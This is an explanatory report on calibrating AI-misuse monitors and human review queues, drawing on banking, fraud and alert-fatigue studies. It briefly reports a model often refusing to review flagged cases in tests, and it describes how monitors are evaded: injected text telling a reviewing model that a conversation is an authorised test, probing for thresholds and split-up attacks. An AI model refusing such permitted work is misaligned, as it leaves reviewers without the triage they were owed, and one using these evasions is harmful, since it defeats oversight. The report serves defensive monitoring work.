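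In October 2026, several users reported that the identity check itself led to their bans. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand who used a paid Claude plan for work. Anthropic blocked the account immediately after the user uploaded a Russian passport, and gave no explanation. It had charged for the subscription two days earlier. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar blocks. One published a letter from Anthropic that cited signals of a policy violation but didn't name the violation.

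Anthropic's published policy allows people to use Claude in New Zealand but not in Russia, and it doesn't mention nationality. Anthropic hadn't confirmed that nationality was the cause, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic's help page gives another possible reason, that it may ban accounts created from an unsupported location. This would include the account of a user who signed up in Russia and later moved. Some users with Chinese passports passed the check, although China isn't a supported country either. The reports come from a handful of people on social media, so they can't show how common the problem is.

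If a check can end in a ban, the company has to include that risk in K_L. Suppose a wrongful ban costs $500 and happens to 1 in 200 legitimate users who take the check. That adds $2.50 to the cost of each check. At $1 per wrong block, a user who expects only one or two blocks is better off accepting them. A security analyst who expects hundreds is still better off taking the check, but would lose the most from a wrongful ban.

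## How many alerts people can review well

Police referrals, account bans and manual approvals all need a person to read the case, so the number of reviewers limits how many alerts a company can handle. Suppose a company has 50 reviewers who each spend 12 minutes on a case. In an eight-hour day, each reviews 40 cases, for a total of 2,000. If the service handles 100 million exchanges a day, the monitor can send reviewers at most 1 exchange in 50,000, or 0.002%.

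The hypothetical monitor exceeds that limit at all three settings. The high setting flags 10,600 exchanges a day, which would take 265 reviewers. The middle setting flags 100,900, which would take about 2,500. Adding the example's second automatic check cuts the middle setting's flags to about 1,810 a day, which 50 people can handle.

When review capacity is the limit, the effective threshold for human review is the lowest score reviewers have time to reach, as with card fraud alerts. If a company keeps its threshold fixed instead, a backlog builds up. A team that can review 2,000 alerts a day but receives 2,200 falls 200 further behind each day, and after a month a new alert waits three days.

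The cost rule can still show whether to hire more reviewers. Suppose 1 in 100 of the alerts just below the cut-off is abuse, and a miss costs $4,000, as in the break-in example. An extra reviewer who reads 40 of these alerts a day and recognises the abuse prevents $1,600 of damage a day on average, which is well above a day's pay in most places.

### From alert to report

Anti-money-laundering teams review alerts in stages. A junior analyst closes the obvious false positives, and a more experienced investigator examines the rest and decides which warrant a suspicious activity report. EY (2018) surveyed banks about what happened to their alerts, mostly in their European operations.

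| Sector | Closed at first triage | Led to a report |
|---|---|---|
| Retail banking | 75.7% | 14.0% |
| Corporate banking | 69.0% | 6.0% |
| Wealth management | 84.7% | 1.0% |
| Markets | 84.6% | 0.2% |

The remaining alerts came from data errors, or an investigator looked into them and found too little to report. Two-thirds of the investigators worked on first triage and only 22% on detailed investigation. In the markets sector, a bank's software commonly went a whole year without producing an alert that led to a report.

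American figures are similar. For *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 large banks told the Bank Policy Institute that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 for every 100 alerts. The ratio is approximate because one report can cover several alerts, and some reports start with an employee's tip. Among the banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports led to one. If both rates held at every bank, about 1 alert in 625 would lead to an inquiry.

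The institute represents banks, which would like lighter rules. Follow-up inquiries also understate how much the authorities use the reports, because investigators can search them in a government database without contacting the bank.

Newer official figures leave the question open. Financial institutions filed a record 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, 8% more than in 2024, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). That total is hard to reconcile with the 4.7 million that ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives for the 2024 fiscal year. The same article reports that over 87% of the investigations US tax authorities recommended for prosecution had a related filing from a financial institution. But suspicious activity reports started only 11.7% of the tax agency's investigations, according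 to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the reporting rules.

Both percentages can be right, because a "related filing" may be a routine report of a large cash deposit that investigators looked up after opening the case. Cato estimates that the agency carried out 2,631 investigations in 2025, so suspicious activity reports started about 310 of them. Other agencies use the reports too, but nobody has a full count of the results. According to MeriTalk's summary of a US Government Accountability Office study, law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so banks can't get feedback on them.

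A threshold can produce far more reports than anyone needs. US banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000, a limit that dates from 1972. Law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4% of these reports in the government's database between 2014 and 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Adjusting the limit for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%.

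### The "95% false positives" claim

Software companies often say that 95% of money-laundering alerts are false positives. An early version of this claim appears in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post on the website of a company that sells detection software. Furst attributes a figure of 90 to 95% to a report by the accounting firm PwC. Sudan, then an executive at a technology company, gives "over 95%" in *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* and credits a legal journal, Global Investigations Review. The PwC report is hard to find, so it is unclear which banks it covered or how PwC counted false positives.

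The figure is plausible as a rough description of the workload. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, about 96% of alerts didn't lead to a report, and in EY's the share ranged from 86% in retail banking to 99.8% in markets. But these surveys don't show how many alerts were mistakes, because an analyst may close an alert on a real launderer, and banks report some innocent customers to protect themselves from fines.

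The 95% is the share of alerts that are false, which corresponds to a precision of 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate customers who get flagged, and it could still be tiny.

### Sampling on both sides of the threshold

Banks tune a threshold by reviewing cases just above and just below it, a method they call above-the-line and below-the-line testing. In EY's survey, 74% of respondents used this method, up from 36% in 2014.

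Suppose a bank's software scores each case from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 70. The bank samples 300 alerts that scored between 70 and 75, and 300 cases that scored between 65 and 70 and raised no alert. Investigators review all 600 in the same way, without seeing the scores. If only one of the alerts deserves a report and none of the other cases do, the bank can raise the threshold so that investigators have fewer alerts to review. If 15 of the cases that raised no alert deserve a report, the threshold is too high.

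The cost rule sets the target share of actual laundering among cases right at the threshold. If the bank would accept 50 wasted reviews to find one launderer, that share should be about 2%, or about 6 cases in a sample of 300.

Below-the-line testing works less well when the target is very low. In the break-in example, the threshold was 1 in 4,001. Showing that the rate in a band of scores was below that would take about 12,000 clean cases, or six days' work for all 50 reviewers. On an AI service, the testing also means that staff read the conversations of people the monitor never flagged, nearly all of them innocent. It finds only the misses near the line, so the sample won't include a well-disguised attack that scores close to zero.

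### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond to alerts less carefully because they get too many, or too many useless ones. The term covers several effects that need different remedies.

One explanation for poor review is that people have too little time or attention for each alert. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians' software had shown them almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, during about 431,000 patient visits. For each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder was 30% lower. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, while the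 others accepted 26.7%.

About a quarter of the reminders had already appeared for the same patient in the same year, and each increase of five percentage points in that share was associated with a 10% drop in acceptance. The total number of patients or visits made no difference to acceptance. This suggests that competition for attention among alerts within a single case matters more than general overwork.

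Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians without changing anyone's alerts, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the theory. Dismissing a reminder can also be the right decision. The study found no sign that people simply get used to an alert over time, because acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline. However, an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

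People also learn to distrust an alarm that is usually wrong. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic studied security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. They surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of those surveyed agreed that their tools often produce false positives. The 99% in the title comes from one analyst, who estimated that this share of alerts were false positives and added that the team still has to look at all of them.

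The software was working correctly when it raised most of these alerts. The interviewees distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", where the software finds what it was built to find, but the cause is innocent. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. A virologist's question to an AI model can also be a benign trigger. Making the monitor better at detecting virology wouldn't prevent the alert, because the monitor has already identified the topic correctly.

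Distrust of security tools may have contributed to the theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target in 2013, according to Alahmadi and colleagues. New software detected the malware that was stealing the data, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's security staff had also switched off the feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews show that analysts distrust their tools, but not how many attacks they miss as a result. The sample was small and not random, and an earlier study the paper discusses found that analysts didn't consider false positives a major problem.

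A company that only asks its reviewers whether they feel tired could miss that they distrust the alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have enough time and trust the system. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a similar effect among breast-screening specialists, who missed 30% of cancers mixed into their normal work but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

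Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became about 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't measurably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the larger studies found weaker effects. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses of rare targets are hasty responses that people can correct if they get the chance. Rarity may therefore cause fewer misses for a reviewer who spends 12 minutes on an account and can reopen it later than for someone glancing at an X-ray.

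Reviewing an account is closer to classifying a case than to finding a hidden object, and rarity can have the opposite effect on classification. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether their answers were right. As examples of one category became rarer, people widened it to include cases they had previously rejected. Immediate feedback made them stricter instead. People who review AI misuse alerts seldom find out whether a user meant harm, so when real abuse is rare they may start treating borderline requests as abuse. This would lead to more wrongful bans, along with or instead of more misses.

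### When a lower threshold catches less abuse

The number of abusive cases that a reviewed system stops is the number in the queue multiplied by the share that reviewers recognise. Lowering the threshold puts more abusive cases in the queue but can reduce the share that reviewers recognise.

In the earlier example, the middle setting and the second automatic check together send reviewers 1,810 alerts a day, of which 810 are real. With 50 reviewers, each alert gets about 13 minutes. If reviewers recognise 90% of the real cases, they stop 729 a day.

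At the lower threshold, the same second check passes on about 873 real cases and 10,000 false ones. Reviewers have less time for each alert, just over two minutes, and only 8% of alerts are real, compared with 45% at the higher threshold. To stop as much abuse as before, they would have to recognise at least 83.5% of the real cases. If they recognise 70%, they stop 611, which is 118 fewer than at the higher threshold. They also have to clear ten times as many innocent users.

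The 70% figure is invented, and no published study seems to measure how reviewers of AI misuse respond to such a change. The studies of clinicians and baggage screening show only that a drop of this size is plausible. A company could measure the drop among its own reviewers by giving two groups the same real cases of misuse in queues of different length and precision.

Additional alerts cause a smaller loss if the team reads the highest-scoring alerts first and leaves the rest unread, because the additional ones are at the bottom of the queue. But the lawsuits against OpenAI suggest that a company that raised an alert and ignored it may be in a worse legal position than one that never raised it. Managers therefore have a reason to insist that staff clear the whole queue, even if they have to rush.

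### Ranking and grouping

A better way to rank alerts than by score alone is to multiply the probability of abuse by the harm a review could prevent, then divide by the time the review takes. Suppose one alert has a 2% chance of being a ransomware attack that would do $100,000 of damage, and takes 20 minutes to review. Each minute of review prevents $100 of expected damage. Another alert has a 60% chance of being a spam campaign that would do $50 of damage, and takes three minutes to review, so each minute prevents $10. The team should review the ransomware alert first, even though it is probably false and ranking by score alone would put the spam alert ahead of it.

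Reviewers may never reach the categories at the bottom of such a ranking, and abusers can find out which ones those are. Setting aside 100 of the 2,000 daily reviews for alerts picked at random from the whole queue would keep some risk of detection in every category. It would also give the company data on alerts it otherwise ignores.

Ranking doesn't stop the monitor from producing bad alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on detection rules for computer networks, repeats an earlier criticism that sorting alerts automatically is an "end of pipe" solution. The furniture shop's alarms would move down the queue, but they would keep coming until someone rewrote the rule.

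Grouping alerts by account removes repeats, which Ancker and colleagues considered a promising target for reducing fatigue. If 1,810 alerts come from 600 accounts, reviewers have 600 cases to read, with an average of 40 minutes for each. They can also see patterns that no single request reveals. Many banks still weren't grouping alerts by customer in 2018, when 53% of EY's respondents reported that their software created alerts separately for each bank account.

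Grouping flags by account can make an innocent user look worse. Thirty flags on one account may all come from one file in the user's project, as probably happened to the disease modeller whose greeting triggered Fable's monitor. The case file should show what caused each flag, so the reviewer can count a shared cause once. Grouping also exposes more of a user's private conversations to staff, and it does little against an attacker who uses a new account for each step.

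### Seeding known cases

Airports in many countries insert fake images of guns and explosives into the X-rays of real luggage. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and managers use the results to find people who need more training.

Such tests may also improve detection directly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. In one version, the researchers mixed in another 50 trials, each with a T that they pointed out afterwards. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. A later experiment suggested that the improvement came from making targets seem more common, rather than from the feedback.

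However, when students looked for two different letters, they improved mainly on the one that appeared more often in the test trials. A company that seeds its queue with last year's jailbreaks may therefore make reviewers better at spotting those but not new ones. The method also takes a lot of reviewers' time. The additional trials made up a sixth of the students' work, equivalent to about 333 of a team's 2,000 daily reviews.

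Other results are less encouraging. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to help people find more rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

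Seeding is an easy way to measure detection, even if it doesn't improve it. If reviewers recognise 85 of 100 seeded misuse cases, their true detection rate is probably between about 77% and 91%. The company should also seed harmless cases that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by banning everyone.

### Language models as first reviewers

Banks were automating first triage by 2018. That year, 74% of EY's respondents had invested, or planned to invest, in software that scores alerts a second time or closes them automatically. In network security, Roelofs et al. (2024) trained a model to combine many weak alerts at a company with over 50,000 employees. The model found all 592 known attacks with 2 false positives. Its real recall may be lower, because the count of misses leaves out attacks that nobody had discovered, but a team could easily read 594 alerts.

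That system wasn't a language model, which can read a whole conversation and explain its verdict. This would help reviewers like several of Alahmadi's interviewees, who complained that their tools give no reasons or context. There is little public evidence on how well language models triage real misuse alerts. The closest results come from Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, where one monitor caught 94% of split-up attacks while staying within the 10% limit on false positives.

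Applying those rates to the 100,900 flags from the middle setting would keep 846 of the 900 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. That total is still more than five times what 50 people can read. This estimate is probably optimistic, because requests that one monitor has already flagged are harder to judge than ordinary harmless traffic.

A language model that reviews alerts before people do helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the monitor. Suppose a queue contains 1,000 false alerts and the model normally closes 90% of them, leaving 100 for people to read. If 600 of the alerts concern virology questions that both systems misclassify, the model closes only 90% of the other 400. That leaves people with 640 false alerts, most of them about virologists. Two systems are especially likely to share mistakes if they were trained on the same written policy or built from the same underlying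 model. A model from another developer, or one that also has access to the account's history, should share fewer mistakes with the monitor.

When a model reviews alerts first, every real case it closes is an additional miss. The model may also refuse to review a case, as Claude Sonnet 5 often did in the *BioFirewall* tests, so a company would need to send refused cases to a person instead of closing them. Attackers can also write text addressed to the reviewing model, claiming that the conversation is an authorised test.

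People therefore need to check a random sample of the alerts that the model closes, without seeing its verdict first. At the middle setting, a model that closed nearly all of the false flags would close about 99,000 alerts a day. Finding no abuse in 300 of them would show only that the error rate was probably below 1%, and 1% of 99,000 is 990, more than the 900 real cases in the queue. To be 95% confident that the model was closing fewer than 90 of those 900 cases, reviewers would need to check about 3,300 closed alerts and find no abuse, which would take the whole team less than two days.

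## Keeping a threshold right as traffic and attackers change

An audit of closed alerts shows how well a company's monitor worked last month. Even if the software hasn't changed, the same threshold can be wrong this month because of drift, meaning change over time in the traffic, the abuse or the guarded model.

### What can drift

The simplest change is in the base rate of abuse. If a new jailbreak spreads on a forum, ten times as many people may attempt the same kind of abuse. The monitor still ranks requests as well as before, but the probabilities it assigns are now too low.

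Legitimate traffic changes too. Biology questions increase when the university term starts, and a new file-upload feature brings in documents unlike anything in the monitor's training data. Either can raise the false-positive rate even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

Attackers may also find wording that the monitor scores low, and recall then falls without any visible sign. Drawing on their work at the travel site Booking.com, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that a company's own product changes shift its traffic overnight, whereas fraudsters gradually move from tactics that fail to ones that work.

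Finally, the company may use the same monitor on a new model. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe on the monitored model's activations accounts for 55% of the weight in the final score for a suspicious exchange. A new model has different activations, so the company has to train a new probe and set the threshold again.

A stronger model also makes each miss more costly, even if the scores stay accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scatter a request across a long text and disguise the answer. The disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A stronger model that lost as much accuracy might still answer as well as Opus 4 did without the disguise. If a new model doubles the cost of a miss in the break-in example to $8,000, the threshold should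 fall from 1 in 4,001 to 1 in 8,001.

### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, the company can correct the scores without retraining anything. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). The correction multiplies the odds from each score by *k*, the new odds of abuse across all traffic divided by the old odds:

corrected *p* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

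This correction generalizes the one for undersampling. Suppose abuse rises from 1 in 100,000 exchanges to 1 in 10,000, so *k* is about 10. A score of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by *k* gives odds of 10 to 99, or about 9%. The company can instead keep the old scores and lower the threshold. If a miss is 300 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold drops from 0.33% to 0.033%.

The hard part is finding out the new base rate. For the invented monitor at its middle setting, a tenfold rise in abuse increases the number of flags by only 8%, from about 100,900 a day to 109,000. A small rise in the false-positive rate, from 0.1% to 0.108%, would produce about the same increase. Reviewers can tell which happened by reading a random sample of flags. Among 1,000 flags, they would find about 83 real cases if abuse had risen tenfold, and about 9 if it hadn't.

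The correction can also move the threshold the wrong way. If attackers adopt a new method and recall drops from 90% to 30%, reviewers will see a third as many real cases. If the company concludes that abuse has fallen by two-thirds, it will correct a 1% score down to 0.34% and let even more abuse through.

Another danger is counting the same change twice. Stripe, a payments company, gave its fraud model a signal for whether a business was under a distributed attack. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, the signal helped less than expected because the model had already picked up the pattern from other information. Multiplying such a model's odds of fraud during an attack would exaggerate the risk and block too many genuine customers.

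### Labels that arrive late or never

A bank eventually counts undisputed payments as genuine, but disputes take time. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's methods, Manapat allows 60 days for them to come in. For a model that goes live at the end of December, Stripe therefore trains on payments up to September and tests on payments from October, so the test data is already two months old at launch.

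Blocked payments never get a label, because nobody can dispute a charge that didn't happen. This is the selective labels problem, in which a system's own decisions determine which outcomes people can see. In an example from Manapat, a company retrains its fraud model after a year with the same features and the same amount of data, and the new model does much worse in testing. The old model had been blocking fraud all year, so the easiest examples were missing from the new data. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat doesn't think that explains such a large drop.

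Current research has the same gap. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests fraud detectors on 16,140 real payments that an earlier system had allowed, 813 of which were fraudulent, so the results can't show how many genuine payments that system blocked.

An AI company rarely learns of abuse that its monitor missed, so most of its labels come from reviewers, who mostly see flagged cases.

### Learning from 100 cards a day

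Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied how a fraud detector can learn under these conditions, using more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. In their main tests, investigators check the 100 most suspicious cards each day and report back immediately, while all other labels arrive a week later.

The researchers trained one random forest on 15 days of investigators' verdicts and another on eight days of older payments with complete labels. They averaged the two probabilities and retrained both forests every day. The table shows results for ten months of 2014 and 2015. The last column gives the chance that the classifier ranks a random fraud above a random genuine payment.

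| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards among the 100 checked | Ranking of all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and older labels, trained separately | 37 | 94% |
| Verdicts only | 32 | 87% |
| Every label at once, with no delay | 30 | 96% |
| Verdicts and older labels, mixed together | 25 | 91% |
| Older labels only | 25 | 94% |

No bank could have the labels in the third row, but comparing it with the last row shows that a week's delay means missing about 5 of every 30 fraudulent cards. Mixing the two kinds of label did not improve results at the top of the queue because the older payments far outnumbered the verdicts.

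The classifier that learned only from verdicts was good at picking the 100 worst cards but poor at ranking the rest. An AI company that adjusts its monitor using only reviewers' verdicts could get the same result without noticing, because its reviewers would see more real misuse in their queue while the scores of ordinary requests became less reliable.

A standard remedy for biased samples gives less weight to the kinds of cases most likely to be selected. Here it reduced the number of fraudulent cards found from 32 to 26. Investigators check the most suspicious cards, so the remedy gave the least weight to the payments that most resembled fraud.

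Frequent retraining on old labels helped little in the 2014–2015 data. With labels delayed by 15 days, a classifier that the researchers never updated found 23 fraudulent cards a day. Daily retraining on the delayed labels raised that to 24, and adding a separate classifier for verdicts raised it to 38. Daily retraining helped more in the 2013 data, raising the count from 20 to 24.

Precision, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent, peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards. A company whose precision rises may be facing more abuse rather than running a better monitor.

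These results carry over to AI, with the large reservation that reviewers have less evidence to judge by. The investigators phone the cardholder, who knows whether the payment was genuine. People who review AI conversations usually have only the text, so they make more mistakes, and a monitor trained on their verdicts will repeat those mistakes.

### Letting some blocked payments through

Payment companies can get labels for payments they would otherwise block by letting a few through. Manapat explains the method with invented numbers. A company processes a million payments and would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50. It lets a random 5% of those through and waits for disputes. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Because the company let through one in 20, it estimates that 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent, a precision of 80%. Another 10,000 fraudulent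 payments scored below 50 and went through, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

The same records can test any other threshold or a new classifier, which an ordinary trial comparing two systems can't do. But in this example, collecting them meant letting 4,000 frauds through. The company can reduce that number by releasing many of the payments that score just above the threshold, where it is least certain, and perhaps 1 in 10,000 of those with the highest scores. It then weights each outcome by one divided by that payment's chance of release.

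Very small chances of release make the estimates unstable. A single released payment with a weight of 10,000 can move the measured recall sharply when it enters the data and again when it drops out. The method also assumes that cases are independent, but a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat therefore recommends releasing or blocking a whole checkout session together.

The harm would be far greater with weapons requests. If an AI company's monitor correctly blocks 20 such requests a day, releasing 5% of them would give one real attacker a day the answer. By the earlier estimates, each answer could cause from $10,000 to $10 million of expected harm.

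The company would also learn little from releasing a weapons answer, because nobody reports back on it the way a cardholder later reports whether a released payment was fraud. A reviewer can judge the blocked request just as well without the user getting the answer. Switching the user to a weaker model is a safer way to get some of the missing evidence, since the user often keeps talking and may reveal what they want.

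### What an AI company can use instead

In a shadow deployment, a new monitor scores live traffic and records what it would have done, while the old monitor keeps making the decisions, so the test doesn't affect users. Fixed datasets are a poor substitute for live traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues set designs to the same refusal rate on the WildChat dataset, the designs' refusal rates on production traffic still differed by a factor of two.

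Reviewers comparing an old monitor with a new one can save time by reading only the exchanges that one flags and the other doesn't. Suppose each would flag 50,000 exchanges a day, and 40,000 of those are the same. That leaves 10,000 that only the old monitor flags and 10,000 that only the new one flags. Reviewers can read a sample of 300 from each group to see which group contains more misuse.

A shadow deployment measures the burden on legitimate users much better than it measures recall, because abuse that both the old and new monitors miss doesn't show up in the results. Attackers also don't respond to the new monitor, since it never blocks them. And if the old monitor cuts an answer off, the new one can't score the rest of it.

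Grading logged traffic afterward can find some of the misuse the monitor missed. A slower, more expensive model can read the whole conversation, including later messages that reveal what the user was doing. But it may miss the same kinds of misuse as the first monitor, and it can't read conversations the company has agreed not to keep.

A company can measure recall directly on a red-team set, a collection of attacks written by testers, because it knows every case is an attack. The set has to be separate from the training data. Cunningham and colleagues used only attacks from testers whose work had never gone into training, so training on a tester's habits couldn't inflate the results. A red-team set goes out of date as attackers change methods, and it can't show how common abuse is.

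Of these methods, only random audits below the threshold can find unfamiliar abuse at its true frequency, but uniform sampling finds too little to be useful when abuse is rare. The middle setting misses 100 abusive exchanges a day among nearly 100 million. If all 50 reviewers spent their combined 2,000 daily reviews on random unflagged exchanges, they would find one miss about every 500 days. If half the misses were among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges, reviewers who sampled only those would find about one a day, but they would learn nothing about the other half.

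A compromise is to sample from every score range, with a higher chance for higher scores, and weight the results as Stripe does. Insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims, which can give them a false picture of what fraud looks like. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) suggests a similar approach for them, choosing claims at random with chances proportional to their estimated probability of fraud.

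### How fresh an audit has to be

Even a perfect audit covers only past decisions. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that past labels can't guarantee today's error rate unless the company assumes a limit on how fast that rate can change. Deng compares two cases, one in which all the decisions still waiting for labels are right and one in which they are all wrong. The company's records so far are the same in both cases.

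With such a limit, the company can calculate how many audits it needs. If α is the highest acceptable error rate, ρ is the allowance for drift since the audits, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, the number of error-free audits must be at least

*n* = log δ / log(1 − (α − ρ))

Checking a 1% limit at 95% confidence takes 299 audits if there has been no drift and 598 if drift could have used up half the limit.

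Including older audits enlarges the sample but requires a larger allowance for drift. Suppose a language model closes alerts, and the company wants to be 95% sure that no more than 1% of the closed alerts are real abuse. Reviewers check 40 closed alerts a day and find no errors, and each verdict takes three days. The error rate could rise by 0.02 percentage points a day.

| Days of audits used | Audits | Highest likely error rate in the audits | Allowance for drift | Total |
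|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1.49% | 0.10% | 1.59% |
| 10 | 400 | 0.75% | 0.15% | 0.90% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.35% | 0.60% |
| 90 | 3,600 | 0.08% | 0.95% | 1.03% |

Five days is too short a period to collect enough audits, but a ninety-day period would include audits too old to reflect current traffic. The company should choose the period before it sees the results, because trying several and keeping the best would make the 95% figure too optimistic.

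Deng tested the approach on public fraud datasets with simulated audits. In one set of online payments, with verdicts arriving after three days, auditing 10% of payments required the least human work. People had to review 23.2% of all payments, counting audits and cases the system couldn't decide. Auditing 5% raised that share to 27.0%, because the system had too little evidence to approve payments automatically. At a 30% audit rate, people reviewed 37.6% of payments, mostly because of the audits.

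The drift allowance mattered even more. That test limited fraud to 2% of automatically approved payments. Allowing for a rise of 0.05 percentage points a day cut the share of payments the system could handle automatically from 84% to 5%. Deng found past data too sparse to show what allowance would be right, so the company has to choose one and justify it.

### Attackers who probe for the threshold

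Anyone who can vary a request and see which versions get through can gradually learn where a monitor's boundary lies. If each new version has a 1% chance of getting past, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but only about a 10% chance in 10 attempts. Limiting attempts can therefore be as effective as lowering the threshold, without affecting people who are rarely flagged.

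Card thieves run huge numbers of stolen card numbers through online shops to see which ones still work. Stripe responded by retraining its models and adding dozens of limits on how many requests its system would process in a short time. The limits alone blocked nearly 40 million of these payments in under a year. Stripe reports that the number of attacks getting through fell by half and that the rate of wrongly blocked payments did not increase.

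The limits suit card testing because few genuine customers try hundreds of cards in a minute, but a virologist using an AI system may be blocked ten times in an afternoon of ordinary work. For AI misuse, repeated blocks on one account are a better reason for a review than for a ban. Attackers can also avoid per-account limits by spreading their attempts over many accounts.

A company could also hide its blocks so that attackers get no feedback, but legitimate users would not know why their answers got worse. Fortune reported that Anthropic hid Fable 5's limits on frontier AI development, then made them visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

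### Emergency rules that outlive their cause

The quickest response to a new attack is often a hand-written rule. Tax and colleagues describe such rules as a stopgap until the classifier has learned to recognise the attack. If nobody removes the rule afterwards, it keeps blocking whatever matches it.

GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes a case from January 2026 in which people who followed an ordinary link to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, got an error for sending too many requests. The cause was a set of rules that GitHub had added during past attacks and never removed. Each rule combined a technical fingerprint of the visitor's software with a pattern of behaviour. The rules blocked every request that matched both, which was only 0.5% to 0.9% of the requests with a suspicious fingerprint.

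GitHub wrongly blocked 3 or 4 of every 100,000 requests. The same rate on the invented AI service would mean about 3,500 wrong blocks a day, but it would raise the middle setting's false flags by only 3.5%, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation. GitHub found the problem because users complained on social media. Its engineers then had to trace the requests through several layers of defences, each with its own log format, to find which layer had blocked them.

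Complaints matter in AI services too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covers service failures in general, so the share for wrongful blocks could be quite different.

GitHub removed the rules that no longer served a purpose. It now treats emergency rules as temporary by default and makes one permanent only after a deliberate, documented decision. Anthropic promised to keep refining the stricter cyber classifier it trained in an emergency to bring Fable 5 back, but it set no deadline. With an expiry date, Anthropic would have had to justify the extra blocks again.

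Deleting an old rule carries some risk because fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks. Before a rule expires, the company should add the attack that prompted it to the red-team set and check that the main classifier catches it.

### A working routine

The schedule below would suit the invented service at its middle setting, with 50 reviewers. The numbers are illustrative, and a company would adjust them to its own traffic.

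| What to check | When | What triggers recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate for each rule, subject and language | Daily | A jump outside the range of the past two months |
| 300 random flags | Weekly | Ten or more real cases, when three is normal |
| 700 unflagged exchanges, mostly high-scoring | Weekly | A kind of abuse that the red-team set doesn't contain |
| Red-team set, with new attacks added | Monthly and before each release | Recall below the level assumed when setting the threshold |
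| Shadow deployment | Before any new monitor or guarded model | Always, since the threshold has to be set again |
| Costs of a miss and a wrong block | With each new model | A change large enough to favour a different setting |

The weekly samples take 1,000 reviews, about a tenth of what the team can do in five days. If abuse had not risen, ten real cases among 300 flags would occur in only about one week in 2,000. A tenfold rise would produce about 25 cases. A threefold rise would produce about eight, so the team might take several weeks to notice it. Blocks overturned on appeal provide further labels.

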